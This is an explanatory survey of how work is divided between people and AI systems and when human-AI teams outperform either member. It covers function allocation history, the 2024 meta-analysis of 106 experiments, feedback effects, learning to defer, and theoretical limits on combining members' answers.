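# Dividing work between people and AI, and how AI systems perform with people and with other machines

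## Background: ways to split a task and how the results are compared

Since the middle of the twentieth century, engineers and psychologists have studied which parts of a job people should do and which parts machines should do, first in aviation, then in factories and power stations, and now with artificial intelligence (AI). Researchers in this field, human factors, call the problem function allocation. AI has widened the problem because AI systems now read medical images, write software and answer customers, which until recently only people could do.

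People often confuse the question of who should do a task (a person, an AI system, or some combination of them) with the question of whether an automated system does worse when it has to deal with a person than when it deals with another machine. Neither answer implies the other. For example, an AI system that plans delivery routes better than any dispatcher may still do badly when it has to agree a route with a driver.

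### Five ways to divide a task

*Function allocation myths process and emerging methods*, a literature review from Idaho National Laboratory, describes a way to divide work that starts by asking whether full automation is mandatory, for example for safety reasons, and whether it is achievable. If either answer is no, someone has to decide how to share the task. A hypothetical insurance office that must pay or refuse claims could use an AI system in five ways.

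- The AI does all of it. It decides every claim and no clerk looks.
- The AI advises and a person decides. The clerk sees each claim together with a recommendation, and makes the decision.
- A person checks the AI's output. The AI decides, and its decision stands unless a clerk reverses it.
- A rule routes each claim to the AI or to a clerk, ideally to whichever is likelier to be right (researchers call this deferral).
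- Each does different steps. The AI pulls dates and amounts out of the documents, and the clerk judges whether the policy covers the damage.

The effect of an AI mistake depends on how the work is divided. A wrong recommendation does harm only if the clerk follows it, but a wrong decision that the clerk is supposed to check does harm unless the clerk notices the error. Under routing, nobody looks at a claim twice, so the results depend heavily on the rule that assigns claims. When the AI does the early steps and misreads a date, the clerk receives the wrong date with no sign that it is wrong.

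### What people and machines each do better

The best-known early attempt at a general rule for dividing work between people and machines comes from air traffic control. *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System* (Fitts, 1951) lists six abilities in which people seemed to surpass the machines of the day and five in which machines surpassed people. Paul Fitts, a psychologist at Ohio State University, edited the report and wrote it with nine other psychologists, who together declined to credit individual chapters.

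| People did better at | Machines did better at |
|---|---|
| Detecting very faint light or sound | Responding fast, and applying great force smoothly and precisely |
| Perceiving patterns in light or sound | Repetitive, routine tasks |
| Improvising and using flexible procedures | Holding information briefly, then erasing it completely |
| Storing a great deal for a long time and recalling the relevant part | Deductive reasoning, including computation |
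| Inductive reasoning | Doing many different things at once |
| Judgment | |

The group based some entries on measurements and others, as it admitted, on informed opinion. The human eye can detect a match flaring 15 miles away on a dark night. But pilots who had been blindfolded and disoriented took an average of 1.55 seconds to begin correcting the aircraft once they could see their instruments, and an autopilot would have responded much sooner.

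Read literally, the list implies that each function should go to whichever party is better at it. Fitts and his co-authors cautioned that nobody could foresee what machines people would later build. They assigned inductive reasoning, or drawing general principles from masses of data, to humans because no one had built a machine that could do it, but machine learning now offers a way. By 1962 Fitts himself thought making such a list was "trivial and somewhat misleading". The rule can still hold when the entries change, but anyone who uses it has to keep updating the list.

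The list also treats each function as one that a person either keeps or hands over whole. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, proposed a finer scheme for deciding what to automate and how far. It splits a task into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying the action out. A designer can set the level of automation separately for each stage, on a ten-step scale that goes back to earlier work by Sheridan and Verplank. At the bottom of the scale, the computer gives no help. Around the middle, it suggests one option and carries it out if the person approves. One step higher, it goes ahead unless the person vetoes the action within a limited time. At the top, it acts alone and ignores the person. The insurance office could let its AI collect documents without supervision but allow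 it only to suggest a payment.

The effects of automation depend on which stage of a task is automated. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* reports an experiment in which thirty people ran a simulated control task at various levels of automation, and the automation failed several times. People benefited most when the machine carried out actions for them, but only while it was working normally. When it failed, the people who had been relieved of that stage recovered worse. The evidence comes from only thirty people and one simulation, though the result fits an argument that was well established by then.

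### The work that automation leaves behind

That argument comes from *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983). Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote mainly about process plants, with some examples from the flight deck. She observed that a designer who regards the operator as unreliable automates whatever can be automated and leaves the operator "an arbitrary collection of tasks". In practice, the operator's job becomes watching the automatic system and taking over when it goes wrong.

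Taking over from automation requires skill, which fades without use. A formerly experienced operator who has spent a long time watching may now control the plant like a beginner, overshooting the target and then overcorrecting. The operator also needs a mental picture of what the plant is doing. Operators who ran plants by hand would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes early to build up that picture, but someone who must act at once doesn't have that time. Takeovers usually happen because something is already wrong, so they require more skill than usual from an operator whose skill has declined under automation.

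Monitoring an automated system is no easier. Bainbridge cited laboratory studies by Mackworth in which even highly motivated people could not keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happened. An alarm can do the monitoring, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. She also argued that even an alert person cannot verify the computer's decisions as it makes them, because the designer installed it to decide faster and weigh more factors than a person can. The person can only judge whether the decisions look acceptable. If human judgment was not good enough to make the decision, it is unclear why it should be used to overrule the computer.

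This applies directly to arrangements in which a person checks an AI's output, but it does not rule all of them out. Some answers, such as the solution to an equation, are much easier to check than to produce. The time available also matters. Bainbridge was writing about operators who must react within seconds or minutes, and she thought people could be impressive problem solvers when nobody was hurrying them. A clerk with an afternoon to review ten claims has an easier job than an operator facing many alarms at once. Her last irony still applies to the clerk, though. The most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the most investment in training that person.

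Bainbridge agreed with other writers of the time that assigning people and machines the tasks each does best was "no longer sufficient", because it ignored how the two fit together and how operators keep up their skills and motivation. This seems a fair criticism of how engineers used the 1951 list, but less fair to the report that contained it. Fitts and his co-authors had already warned that pilots who lean on the autopilot may lose their skill in manual control, and that monitoring is among the worst kinds of work for keeping people alert. They even proposed that machines should monitor people instead. They offered this as a hypothesis to test, and the chairman of the committee that submitted the report expected readers to dispute it.

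Dekker and Woods (2002), in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra*, rejected the whole method. (MABA-MABA, for "men are better at, machines are better at", is a nickname for such lists.) They disputed the idea of substitution, which assumes that a designer can replace a person with a machine at one step and leave the rest of the work unchanged. They argued that the real effects of automation are qualitative, because it transforms what people do and forces them to adapt their skills and routines. In their view, asking "who does what" therefore cannot bring progress, and designers should ask how to make people and automation work well together.

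Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, retell a case from a 1996 study by Cook and Woods in which hospital teams received new equipment for monitoring patients during heart surgery. To follow rapid changes in blood pressure, the teams had to do a long set-up before each operation, which involved plugging in cables, labelling channels, zeroing the sensors and calling up a particular window. They came to call the resulting screen "normal", although someone had to rebuild it every time. Comparing what people and monitors each do well would probably not have revealed this extra work.

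The objection's implications are less clear. Parasuraman and colleagues accepted its premise two years earlier, writing that automation changes human activity and does not merely supplant it, and they took this as a reason to choose levels of automation with care. *Incorporating a ‘ladder of trust’ into dynamic Allocation of Function* (2024) likewise keeps the allocation of tasks but has designers consider ethics and cooperation along with actions. Keeping allocation seems more useful, because an insurer that buys an AI system still has to decide who handles which claims, and the advice to make people and machines get along does not settle that. The objection is stronger as a point about evidence. If automation changes the person's work, nobody can predict how a new arrangement will perform by adding up how well the person and the machine did their separate parts beforehand, so someone has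 to measure how they perform together.

### Human alone, AI alone and team

A full experiment measures how well the human alone, the AI alone, and the two working as a team perform the same task. The result is augmentation if the team does better than the human alone, and complementarity if it does better than both the human alone and the AI alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone use the term "synergy" for complementarity. Their pooled analysis of 106 experiments found that the average team did worse than its better member working alone.

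Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, state the definition in terms of loss, a number that measures how far a set of answers is from the truth. Write L_H for the loss of the human alone, L_AI for that of the AI alone and L_team for that of the team, all on the same cases. Complementarity holds when

L_team < min(L_H, L_AI),

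and augmentation needs only L_team < L_H. Suppose that the insurance office tries all three arrangements on 100 old claims whose right outcome it knows, and counts the share of wrong decisions as the loss. The scores are invented.

| Arrangement | Right decisions out of 100 | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Human alone | 70 | 0.30 |
| AI alone | 85 | 0.15 |
| Team | 80 | 0.20 |

The team gets ten more claims right than the clerk does alone, so there is augmentation. There is no complementarity, because the team's loss of 0.20 is greater than the smaller of the two solo losses, the AI's 0.15. The team could get this result if, for example, the clerk corrected 5 of the AI's 15 mistakes and wrongly overruled it on 10 of the 85 claims it had right (85 + 5 − 10 = 80). A study that left out the AI-alone row would truthfully report that the AI helped the clerk, but its readers would not learn that the AI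 alone got five more claims right than the team.

The relevant comparison depends on the decision being made. If the law requires a human decision, AI alone is not an option, so the practical question is augmentation. An office that could replace the clerk with AI needs to know whether the clerk adds anything to what the AI does alone.

Ferrario and colleagues list several limits of complementarity as a standard. It is relative, so a poor clerk and a poor AI can achieve it together and still be wrong most of the time. It is also a yes-or-no property, so it counts a tiny gain the same as a large one and leaves out any extra hours the gain may have required. An overall gain can hide a loss for some group of claimants. Calculating complementarity also requires knowing the right answers, so a clerk cannot use it to decide whether to trust the AI on a new claim.

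### Comparing human partners with machine partners

These three arrangements do not show whether an AI system does worse with people than with other machines, because in them the AI works either alone or with a person. To find out, an experimenter has to keep the AI system the same and change only whether its partner is a person or another machine.

Suppose an AI agent that books travel is tested twice. In the first trial, another program sends it a complete list of dates, budget and passport details, and the booking succeeds. In the second, a person types "something cheap on Friday" and ends up with the wrong flight. These trials do not show that the agent is bad with people, because it also had less information in the second. The person may not have known the budget, and a program that lacked the same information might have done no better. A fair test therefore gives the person and the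 program the same trip to book, the same facts, the same channel and time limit, and the same scoring.

If the person knows the budget but doesn't mention it, the omission is a real effect of having a human partner, and the experiment should count it. To find out why a booking failed, the experimenter can run another trial and give the full sheet of facts directly to the agent. Success would mean the facts were getting lost on the way, and another failure would mean the agent could not use them. The raw failure rate with ordinary customers may matter most to someone deciding whether to release the agent to the public, but it does not show why bookings fail.

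Partners also differ in ability. Suppose pairs of machines score 90 on a joint task and pairs of people score 70. A mixed pair that scores 80 does worse than two machines, but people's lower skill at the task is enough to explain that. If the mixed pair scores 60, below both kinds of matched pair, the partners are probably hindering each other. A score of 70 is harder to interpret, because in some tasks the weaker partner limits the pair's score, and 70 would then be expected. The experimenter needs the scores from pairs of people to tell these cases apart.

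The comparison also depends on which machine partner is used. A copy of the AI system does things the same way and in the same order, so it will work with the original better than almost any other partner could. An experimenter who compares people only with copies may find a large gap and blame the people, when a program from another developer would have done just as badly.

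## What 106 pooled experiments say about human-AI teams

Researchers have run many experiments that score the human alone, the AI alone and the team on the same task. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled the results of such experiments in a meta-analysis, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*. They searched three research databases for work published between January 2020 and June 2023 and found 5,126 papers. They kept the 74 that reported an original experiment in which a person and an AI system did a task together, gave scores for all three arrangements, and included enough detail to calculate the differences and their uncertainty. These papers described 106 experiments, many of which tested several versions of the team, so the analysis contains 370 separate results, or effect sizes.

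Some experiments measured accuracy and others measured error or quality. To put them on one scale, Vaccaro and colleagues converted each result to Hedges' g. This is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores, with a small correction for bias. If scores on a test had a standard deviation of 10 points, a g of −0.23 would put the team about 2.3 points behind. By convention, an effect of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

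### Better than people, worse than the better member

On average, teams did worse than the human alone or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23, with a 95% interval from −0.39 to −0.07), but much better than the human alone (g = 0.64, from 0.53 to 0.74). On average, then, the experiments showed augmentation but not complementarity. The first figure is fairly robust, since it stayed between −0.28 and −0.19 when any one result, experiment or paper was left out. The second may be too high, because Vaccaro and colleagues found signs of publication bias in favour of studies in which the AI helped people and chose not to correct for it.

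The gain over people alone may also come mostly from a strong AI improving the results of weaker people. One referee, whose comments appear in Nature Human Behaviour's *Peer Review Information*, pointed out that in that case the same could be said of Google or Photoshop. The draft had called this gain "weak synergy". The referee proposed "augmentation", and the final paper adopted that term.

The individual results varied a great deal, and almost none of the variation came from chance differences in who took part. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (2024), the preprint of the analysis, breaks down 315 results from decision tasks scored by accuracy. In 140 of them (44%), the team scored higher than both the person and the AI working alone, though some of these leads were probably luck. Many teams can therefore work well even when the average result is a loss.

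### Which member was better alone

The factor that best separated gains from losses was whether the human or the AI did better alone.

| Better alone | Effect sizes | Team against the better member | Team against the human alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 249 | −0.54 | 0.74 |
| Human | 121 | 0.46 | 0.40 |

When the AI was better than the person, adding the person made the results worse than the AI's own, but people who were better than the AI still did better with its help.

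In more than 95% of the teams, the person saw the AI's output and then made the final decision, so the result depended on how well the person could tell good advice from bad. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better than the AI at a task are also better at judging when to trust it. They illustrate this with a 2023 study by Cabrera, Perer and Hong, which kept the interface, participant pool and AI accuracy the same across several tasks.

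| Task | Human alone | AI alone | Team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying images of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Arithmetic supports their reading. A person who accepted the AI's answer on a random 78% of the hotel reviews, and guessed as well as usual on the rest, would also score 69% (0.78 × 73 + 0.22 × 55). People could therefore have reached the hotel result without being able to tell good advice from bad. Randomly mixing answers that are 73% and 81% accurate can't produce 90% accuracy, so the people classifying birds were probably using the advice selectively. But this is one study, and reviews and birds differ in many other ways.

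*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) describes another possible cause, a "dominance trap" in which people correct the AI less when it is much stronger than they are. This could explain why such teams gain nothing, but it cannot by itself explain a loss. If people never corrected the AI, the team would match it and g would be zero. For the team to do worse than the AI, people must still overrule it and be wrong more often than right when they do.

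### Decisions, created content and divided tasks

Results also depended on the kind of task. In decision tasks, where people chose among options or gave a number, teams did worse than their better member (g = −0.27, from −0.44 to −0.10). MIT Sloan's press release, *Humans and AI* (2024), lists classifying deepfakes, forecasting demand and diagnosing patients as examples. In creation tasks, where people produced text, images or other open-ended content, the average effect was positive (g = 0.19, from −0.09 to 0.48). The difference between the two kinds of task is statistically significant, but the gain in creation tasks is not, and it is based on 34 effect sizes, compared with 336 for decision tasks.

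Vaccaro and colleagues think human-AI teams do better on creation tasks than on decision tasks because creation tasks mix work that needs insight with routine work, such as boilerplate text, that an AI can do at least as well as a person. In most of the decision tasks, the AI and the person each made the whole decision, and the person then chose between the two answers. This suggests giving the person and the AI different parts of the work from the start, but only three of the 106 experiments did so.

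- Physical therapists gave the AI feedback on its analysis of each patient, and the AI then produced the assessment. The team was right 93% of the time, against 75% for the therapists and 87% for the AI.
- An AI system classified the images on which it was more confident than it expected a person to be, and passed the rest to a person. The team scored 84%, the human alone 67% and the AI alone 75%.
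- An AI system drafted summaries of posts and people edited them. The summaries scored 5.5 out of 7, below the 5.8 that people achieved alone and above the AI's 4.7.

The average across these experiments was positive, but the interval ran from −0.42 to 0.87, so this is weak evidence on whether dividing the work helps in general. The third experiment is also a counterexample to the press release, which lists summarising social media posts among the creative tasks in which teams often beat both members.

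### Explanations and confidence scores

Many researchers have tried to improve teams by showing people the reasons for a recommendation or how confident the AI is in it. In the pooled results, neither made a significant difference. Teams averaged −0.25 against their better member when the AI gave explanations and −0.21 when it did not. They averaged −0.12 with confidence scores and −0.29 without them, an improvement small enough to be due to chance. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers focus less on these features and more on the type of task, the division of labour and how well each member performs alone.

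*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) suggests one reason explanations might not help. The experiment used cases on which the AI was about as accurate as people, so that neither would dominate. Explanations made people rely more on the AI's recommendations, including the wrong ones.

*Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026) reanalyses that experiment and shows that the teams' advantage over people working alone depended on whether the AI was right. Teams beat people alone by 6.3, 11.3 and 24.7 percentage points in the three tasks on questions the AI answered correctly, but did worse than people alone on all 23 questions it got wrong. The reanalysis also compares the teams with an ideal team that takes the AI's answer whenever it is correct and otherwise keeps the person's own. Teams achieved only 38%, 36% and 21% of the ideal team's lead over the better member.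 An explanation that makes people accept more of both correct and incorrect advice helps on some questions and hurts on others, so the average may barely change.

### Feedback and the chance to learn

People who never find out which answers were right are unlikely to learn when to trust the AI. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, argue that participants in most of the pooled experiments were in this position. They reviewed all 74 papers and recorded whether participants had practice trials, how many cases they saw, and whether they were told the right answer after deciding (outcome feedback). Typically, participants came for one session, had no practice, judged 30 cases and received no feedback. Participants received feedback in only 10 of the 74 papers, which supplied 98 of the 370 effect sizes.

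The researchers then compared the results with and without feedback, again measuring each team against its better member.

| Condition | Effect sizes | g | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 272 | −0.17 | −0.37 to 0.00 |
| Feedback | 98 | 0.12 | −0.28 to 0.34 |
| Explanations without feedback | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
| Explanations with feedback | 24 | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |

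The last two rows cover only the experiments in which the AI gave explanations, where the difference is large, at 0.60 (from 0 to 0.94). Where the AI gave no explanations, feedback made no clear difference. Berger and colleagues infer that explanations help mainly when people can use feedback to check how reliable the AI is. For example, someone who sees both the explanations and the feedback could notice that the AI tends to be wrong when it relies on a particular feature of an image. Without feedback, an explanation may only make the advice more persuasive.

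They therefore think the 2024 conclusion is too pessimistic, because it is based mostly on experiments that made learning difficult. They add that their own figures may understate the benefit of feedback, since most studies averaged over all trials, including the early ones in which participants had learned little.

This comparison was between studies, because none of the 74 studies compared participants who received feedback with participants who didn't. The ten studies with feedback also differed from the rest in their tasks, AI systems and participants, and any of these differences could have produced the gap. According to the supplement to the reanalysis, 36 of the 98 effect sizes with feedback come from the experiment by Bansal and colleagues, which matched the AI's accuracy to people's. Matching accuracy probably favours complementarity with or without feedback. There is even less evidence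 for the most important comparison, because only four of the ten feedback studies used explanations. Berger and colleagues also count 172 effect sizes involving explanations, whereas Vaccaro and colleagues count 142.

Berger and colleagues acknowledge that their results are correlational. In twelve further models, they included the factors from the 2024 analysis alongside feedback, and the effects were in the same direction each time. However, the 2024 data label the better member only as "human" or "AI", so an AI that leads by one point counts the same as one that leads by twenty. A model that uses this label cannot fully adjust for how evenly matched the human and AI were.

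The reanalysis also found some evidence within studies. In three datasets with results for every trial, participants learned to side with a better AI over time, provided they had informative signals to learn from. This makes the proposed mechanism more believable, but following a better AI more often only moves the team's score closer to the AI's. To outperform the AI, people also have to learn which of its answers to reject.

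The recoding shows that the 2024 average mostly describes people who had little opportunity to learn. Finding out whether feedback would turn the average loss into a gain will take an experiment that varies the feedback. Even if it does, many jobs don't provide such feedback. An insurance clerk who wrongly refuses a claim may hear about it on appeal, but one who pays a false claim may never find out. In the press release *Human learning is an underestimated factor in the success of human–AI teams* (2026), Stefan Herzog, who co-wrote the reanalysis, notes that a chatbot cannot fill this gap by itself because its answers can be wrong and are not independent feedback.

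### Old models, short sessions and hindsight

All 370 effect sizes come from laboratory or online experiments, and 332 of them come from experiments that lasted a single session. They cannot show what happens after months of working with an AI system, when people may know its weaknesses better but may also have lost some of their own skill, as Bainbridge warned.

The AI systems were also old by current standards. Teams using models simpler than deep neural networks did much worse than their better member alone (g = −0.59), while those using deep networks roughly matched it (−0.02). The average effect also rose from −0.56 for papers published in 2020 to 0.11 for those from the first half of 2023. Judging by these figures alone, the loss might disappear as AI improves.

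*AutoAnalysis* (2026), an automated follow-up covering generative AI, points the other way. It again finds that teams do better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than their better member (g = −0.35, from −0.52 to −0.18). One possible reason is that newer systems beat people at more tasks, and the earlier teams fell short of their better member when the AI was better than the person. But the second figure rests on only 171 effect sizes, compared with 1,955 for the first, because few experimenters measured how the AI did alone.

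The comparison with the better member also relies on hindsight. Vaccaro and colleagues identified that member from each experiment's results, but an employer has to choose before seeing any results. Compared with the AI alone in every experiment, whether or not the AI was better, teams averaged a g of 0.30, with an interval from −0.03 to 0.62, so giving every task to the AI would probably not have beaten the teams overall. When two members are about equally good, the one with the higher score has usually had some luck, which also makes the standard slightly too high. Neither objection applies when the AI is known to be much better than the person, which an employer can check by testing both separately on old cases.

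Average scores also don't reflect how serious each mistake is. Another referee objected that people supervise AI in high-stakes work mainly to catch rare, serious errors, which barely affect an average. In response, Vaccaro and colleagues added that a person may be worth including for this reason even when the AI is more accurate and cheaper, and suggested scoring errors by their expected cost. If a clerk makes two extra small mistakes in every hundred claims but stops one ruinous payment, the team is less accurate than the AI alone, but the insurer may still prefer it.

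## When a team can beat its better member: the mathematics

Whether a team beats its better member depends on how often both members are wrong on the same cases and how well the team settles their disagreements. Suppose a person and an AI system answer the same 1,000 yes-or-no questions, and the person gets 80% right and the AI gets 90% right. If their errors are independent, the AI is as accurate on the questions the person gets wrong as on those the person gets right.

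| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Person right | 720 | 80 |
| Person wrong | 180 | 20 |

They disagree on 260 questions (180 + 80), and one of them is right each time. On the other 740 they give the same answer, and a team that accepts shared answers gets 720 of those right. To beat the AI's 900, the team has to choose the right answer in more than 180 of the 260 disagreements (about 69.2%).

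When the person and the AI disagree, a team that always sided with the AI would score 69.2%. To do better, the team has to be right more often than wrong when it overrules the AI. The person is right in only 31% of disagreements (80/260), so overruling the AI at random makes the team worse.

Now suppose that both get the same 60 questions wrong, while each is right as often as before. Only the AI is right on 140 questions and only the person on 40, so they disagree on just 180. The share of disagreements the team must settle correctly to match the AI rises to 77.8% (140/180). The team's best possible score also falls, from 980 to 940, because it can't get a question right by choosing between two wrong answers.

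### The general rule

Write e_H and e_AI for the shares of cases that the person and the AI get wrong, and j for the share that both get wrong. Only the AI is right on e_H − j of the cases, and only the person on e_AI − j. If the AI is the better member, the team beats it when q, the share of disagreements it settles correctly, satisfies

q > (e_H − j) / (e_H + e_AI − 2j).

If the person is better, e_AI replaces e_H in the numerator. Researchers usually express the overlap in errors as a correlation, ρ, which is 0 for independent errors and positive when the two are wrong together more often than that. It is related to j by

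j = e_H·e_AI + ρ·√(e_H(1 − e_H)·e_AI(1 − e_AI)).

For the person and the AI above, this gives:

| Both wrong | Error correlation | Disagreements | Bar to beat the AI | Best possible score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.17 | 300 | 66.7% | 1,000 |
| 20 | 0 | 260 | 69.2% | 980 |
| 60 | 0.33 | 180 | 77.8% | 940 |
| 100 | 0.67 | 100 | 100% | 900 |

In the last row, the person is wrong wherever the AI is wrong, so the AI is right in every disagreement and the team cannot beat the AI alone. When the two members are equally accurate, the bar is 50% however correlated their errors are. Shared errors then only reduce the number of disagreements from which the team can gain.

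Campagner and colleagues proved an equivalent rule and published counts from seven clinical tests, five of them with a simulated AI. Clinicians made a diagnosis, saw the AI's answer and then made a final decision. The bars below are calculated from those counts.

| Task | Better alone | Bar | Disagreements settled correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spinal X-rays | Human | 51.5% | 85.6% |
| Colorectal lesions on video | Human | 58.1% | 69.2% |
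| Ulcerative colitis on video | Human | 55.0% | 57.9% |
| Small-bowel lesions on video | AI | 57.4% | 55.9% |
| Knee MRI scans | AI | 56.0% | 48.9% |
| Heart traces (ECG) | AI | 67.6% | 55.5% |
| Bleeding risk on video | AI | 67.9% | 52.1% |

The first three teams beat both members, and the other four did worse than the AI. Overlapping errors make a gain harder but don't rule it out. In the colorectal study, the endoscopists and the AI were both wrong on 1,371 of 10,580 readings, about twice the 663 expected if their errors were independent, and the team still gained.

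### Deferral

In these examples, the team has both answers before it chooses between them. Under deferral, a rule first assigns each case to one member, and only that member answers. Triage in breast cancer screening can work this way.

*Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) calls its version "learning to defer". It extends an older method, rejection learning, in which a model passes a case on when it is unsure and incurs a fixed penalty each time. That penalty does not depend on how well the next decision-maker will do. The paper's example is a model that is poor at detecting melanomas without pigment. Rejection learning would pass these cases to a doctor, but if the doctor is even worse at them, the model should answer despite its uncertainty.

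In *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, Mozannar and Sontag (2020) describe the system as a predictor, h, and a router, r, which they call a rejector.

1. The predictor takes a case, x, and produces an answer, h(x).
2. The router takes the same case and outputs 0 to keep that answer or 1 to send the case to a person.
3. If the case goes to a person, that person's answer, m, becomes the system's answer. The person may have information that the AI lacks.
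4. Training compares the system's answer with the right answer, y, and adjusts both the predictor and the router to reduce the errors.

The combined loss is the average over all cases of

1[h(x) ≠ y]·1[r(x) = 0] + 1[m ≠ y]·1[r(x) = 1],

where 1[…] equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The first term counts the predictor's mistakes on the cases it keeps, and the second counts the person's mistakes on the rest. To minimise this loss, the predictor should give the most probable answer, and the router should send a case to the person whenever the person is at least as likely to be right about it.

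Suppose the 1,000 questions come in two kinds that the router can tell apart.

| Kind | Questions | Person right | AI right | Sent to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 800 | 620 | 780 | AI |
| Unusual | 200 | 180 | 120 | Person |
| All | 1,000 | 800 | 900 | |

The system gets 960 right (780 + 180), and the person answers only a fifth of the questions. If the AI were right on 90% of each kind of question and the person on 80%, the router would send the person nothing and the system would get 900 right. Donahue and colleagues proved a general form of this in 2022, as recounted in *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (Ferrario, 2026). If one member does at least as well as the other on every kind of case, and the team's loss on each kind is between the two members' losses, the team cannot beat the better member.

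Mozannar and Sontag show that training the best possible predictor and adding a router afterwards can fail when the predictor is too simple to learn everything. In their example, the expert is perfect on the larger of two groups of cases, and the predictor can only draw a straight boundary between the answers. A predictor trained on all the cases would probably do badly on both groups. The better system sends the larger group to the expert and trains the predictor only on the smaller group.

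They therefore train the two parts together by treating "defer" as one more possible answer. Training rewards the model for giving the right answer and, on cases that the expert got right, also for deferring. They proved that minimising this training loss leads to the ideal rule, but only if the model can represent every possible function. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) points out that the guarantee doesn't carry over to restricted models, because training with the earlier losses may not find a model that makes no errors even if the chosen family contains one. Later methods address this and extend deferral to several experts and to numerical predictions.

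All of this requires training data that include each case, the right answer and the decision a person made on it. Madras and colleagues note that the decisions can come from many people, since people tend to make similar mistakes, but they had such difficulty obtaining real decisions that they partly simulated theirs. An insurer has years of clerks' decisions but often doesn't know which were right. The records also go out of date. Once the router is running, clerks stop seeing the claims that the AI keeps, so the insurer has to send them a random sample of those claims to check whether the comparison still holds.

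### The No Free Lunch theorem

Without such records, a team might try to use confidence instead. Each member would state the probability of a "yes", and a fixed formula would combine the two numbers. Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) proved in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* that no such formula is safe unless it essentially always follows the same member.

The theorem concerns yes-or-no questions and two or more members whose probabilities are calibrated. For example, among the cases to which a calibrated member gives a 70% chance of yes, the answer is yes in 70%. A collaboration strategy is any deterministic function that turns the members' probabilities into a yes or a no.

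- A strategy is *reliable* if it is at least as accurate as the least accurate member in every possible setting.
- A strategy is *non-collaborative* if it always gives the answer of one particular member (yes above 50%, no below, and one fixed answer at exactly 50%) whenever every member's probability is strictly between 0 and 1.

The theorem is: "Every reliable collaboration strategy is non-collaborative."

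An invented set of 32 questions, built by the method used in the proof, shows the difficulty.

| Questions | Right answer | Person's probability of yes | AI's probability of yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Yes | 60% | 10% |
| 2 | No | 60% | 0% |
| 27 | No | 0% | 10% |

Both members are calibrated, since the answer is yes in 3 of the 5 cases marked 60% and in 3 of the 30 marked 10%. The person alone says yes to five questions and gets 30 of the 32 right. The AI alone always says no and gets 29 right. A team that averages the probabilities puts the three "yes" questions at 35%, so it says no to everything and also gets 29 right. If the two members swap roles for 32 more questions, each member alone gets 59 of the 64 right, while the team gets 58, whether it averages the probabilities or follows the more confident member.

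The proof extends this to every strategy. Wherever a strategy differs from a member's answer, Peng and colleagues can construct a set of cases on which it does worse than that member and no better than any other. A strategy that doesn't always follow the same member differs from each member somewhere. Mixing these sets, one for each member, produces a setting in which the strategy does worse than every member.

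The team needs to know how often a member is right when the other one disagrees, but calibration only describes how often that member is right on average. In the 64 questions, the answer is always yes when one member says 60% and the other says 10%. Someone with records of both members' probabilities and the outcomes could notice this and get all 64 right.

A team can keep its guarantee without such records if it follows the same member every time, except when another member is certain, with a probability of exactly 0 or 1. A calibrated member who is certain is never wrong, so these overrides can only help. In practice, this means giving either the person or the AI the decision and letting the other correct only obvious mistakes. A probability of 95% is not enough, because a member who is 95% sure may be wrong in exactly the cases where the other disagrees.

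The theorem shows only that a strategy must fail in some setting, and that setting may be rare in practice. It also depends on scoring answers as right or wrong. If the score is the squared error of the probabilities, averaging the members' probabilities always does at least as well as the worst member. Peng and colleagues leave open whether the result extends to questions with more than two possible answers.

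A team with partial knowledge can sometimes do better. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, studied a person who estimates a number with help from an AI of uncertain quality. The person knows how the AI's estimates relate to their own, which is cheap to check, but not how closely they track the truth. If the person knew this too, any new information from the AI would help. Without it, a rule that uses the AI is guaranteed to improve on the person alone only if

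γ < δ × (share of the variance in the person's estimates that is error),

where γ is the largest plausible covariance between the two members' errors, and δ is the smallest plausible covariance between the AI's estimate and the truth. If the errors are independent or negatively correlated, any positive δ is enough. If they are positively correlated, the guarantee requires a better AI or a worse person. Byun and Wilder compared people with language models on forecasting and social science questions and found positively correlated errors. Telling the models to look for factors that others may have missed reduced the correlation but did not consistently remove it.

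### Error correlation and confidence

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, tried to find the correlation above which no combination of answers and confidence scores can beat the better member. In their model, each member sees noisy evidence and reports a confidence based on it. They measure how well confidence tracks correctness with d, the distance in standard deviations between the average evidence for "yes" cases and for "no" cases. For two equally accurate members, this critical correlation roughly equals their accuracy, but only when that accuracy is close to 50%.

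They also bound the gain in accuracy below that threshold. With Δd for the difference between the two members' d and e* for the better member's error rate,

Δd / (2√π·√(1 + Δd²)) ≤ gain ≤ √(2·Δd·e*/π).

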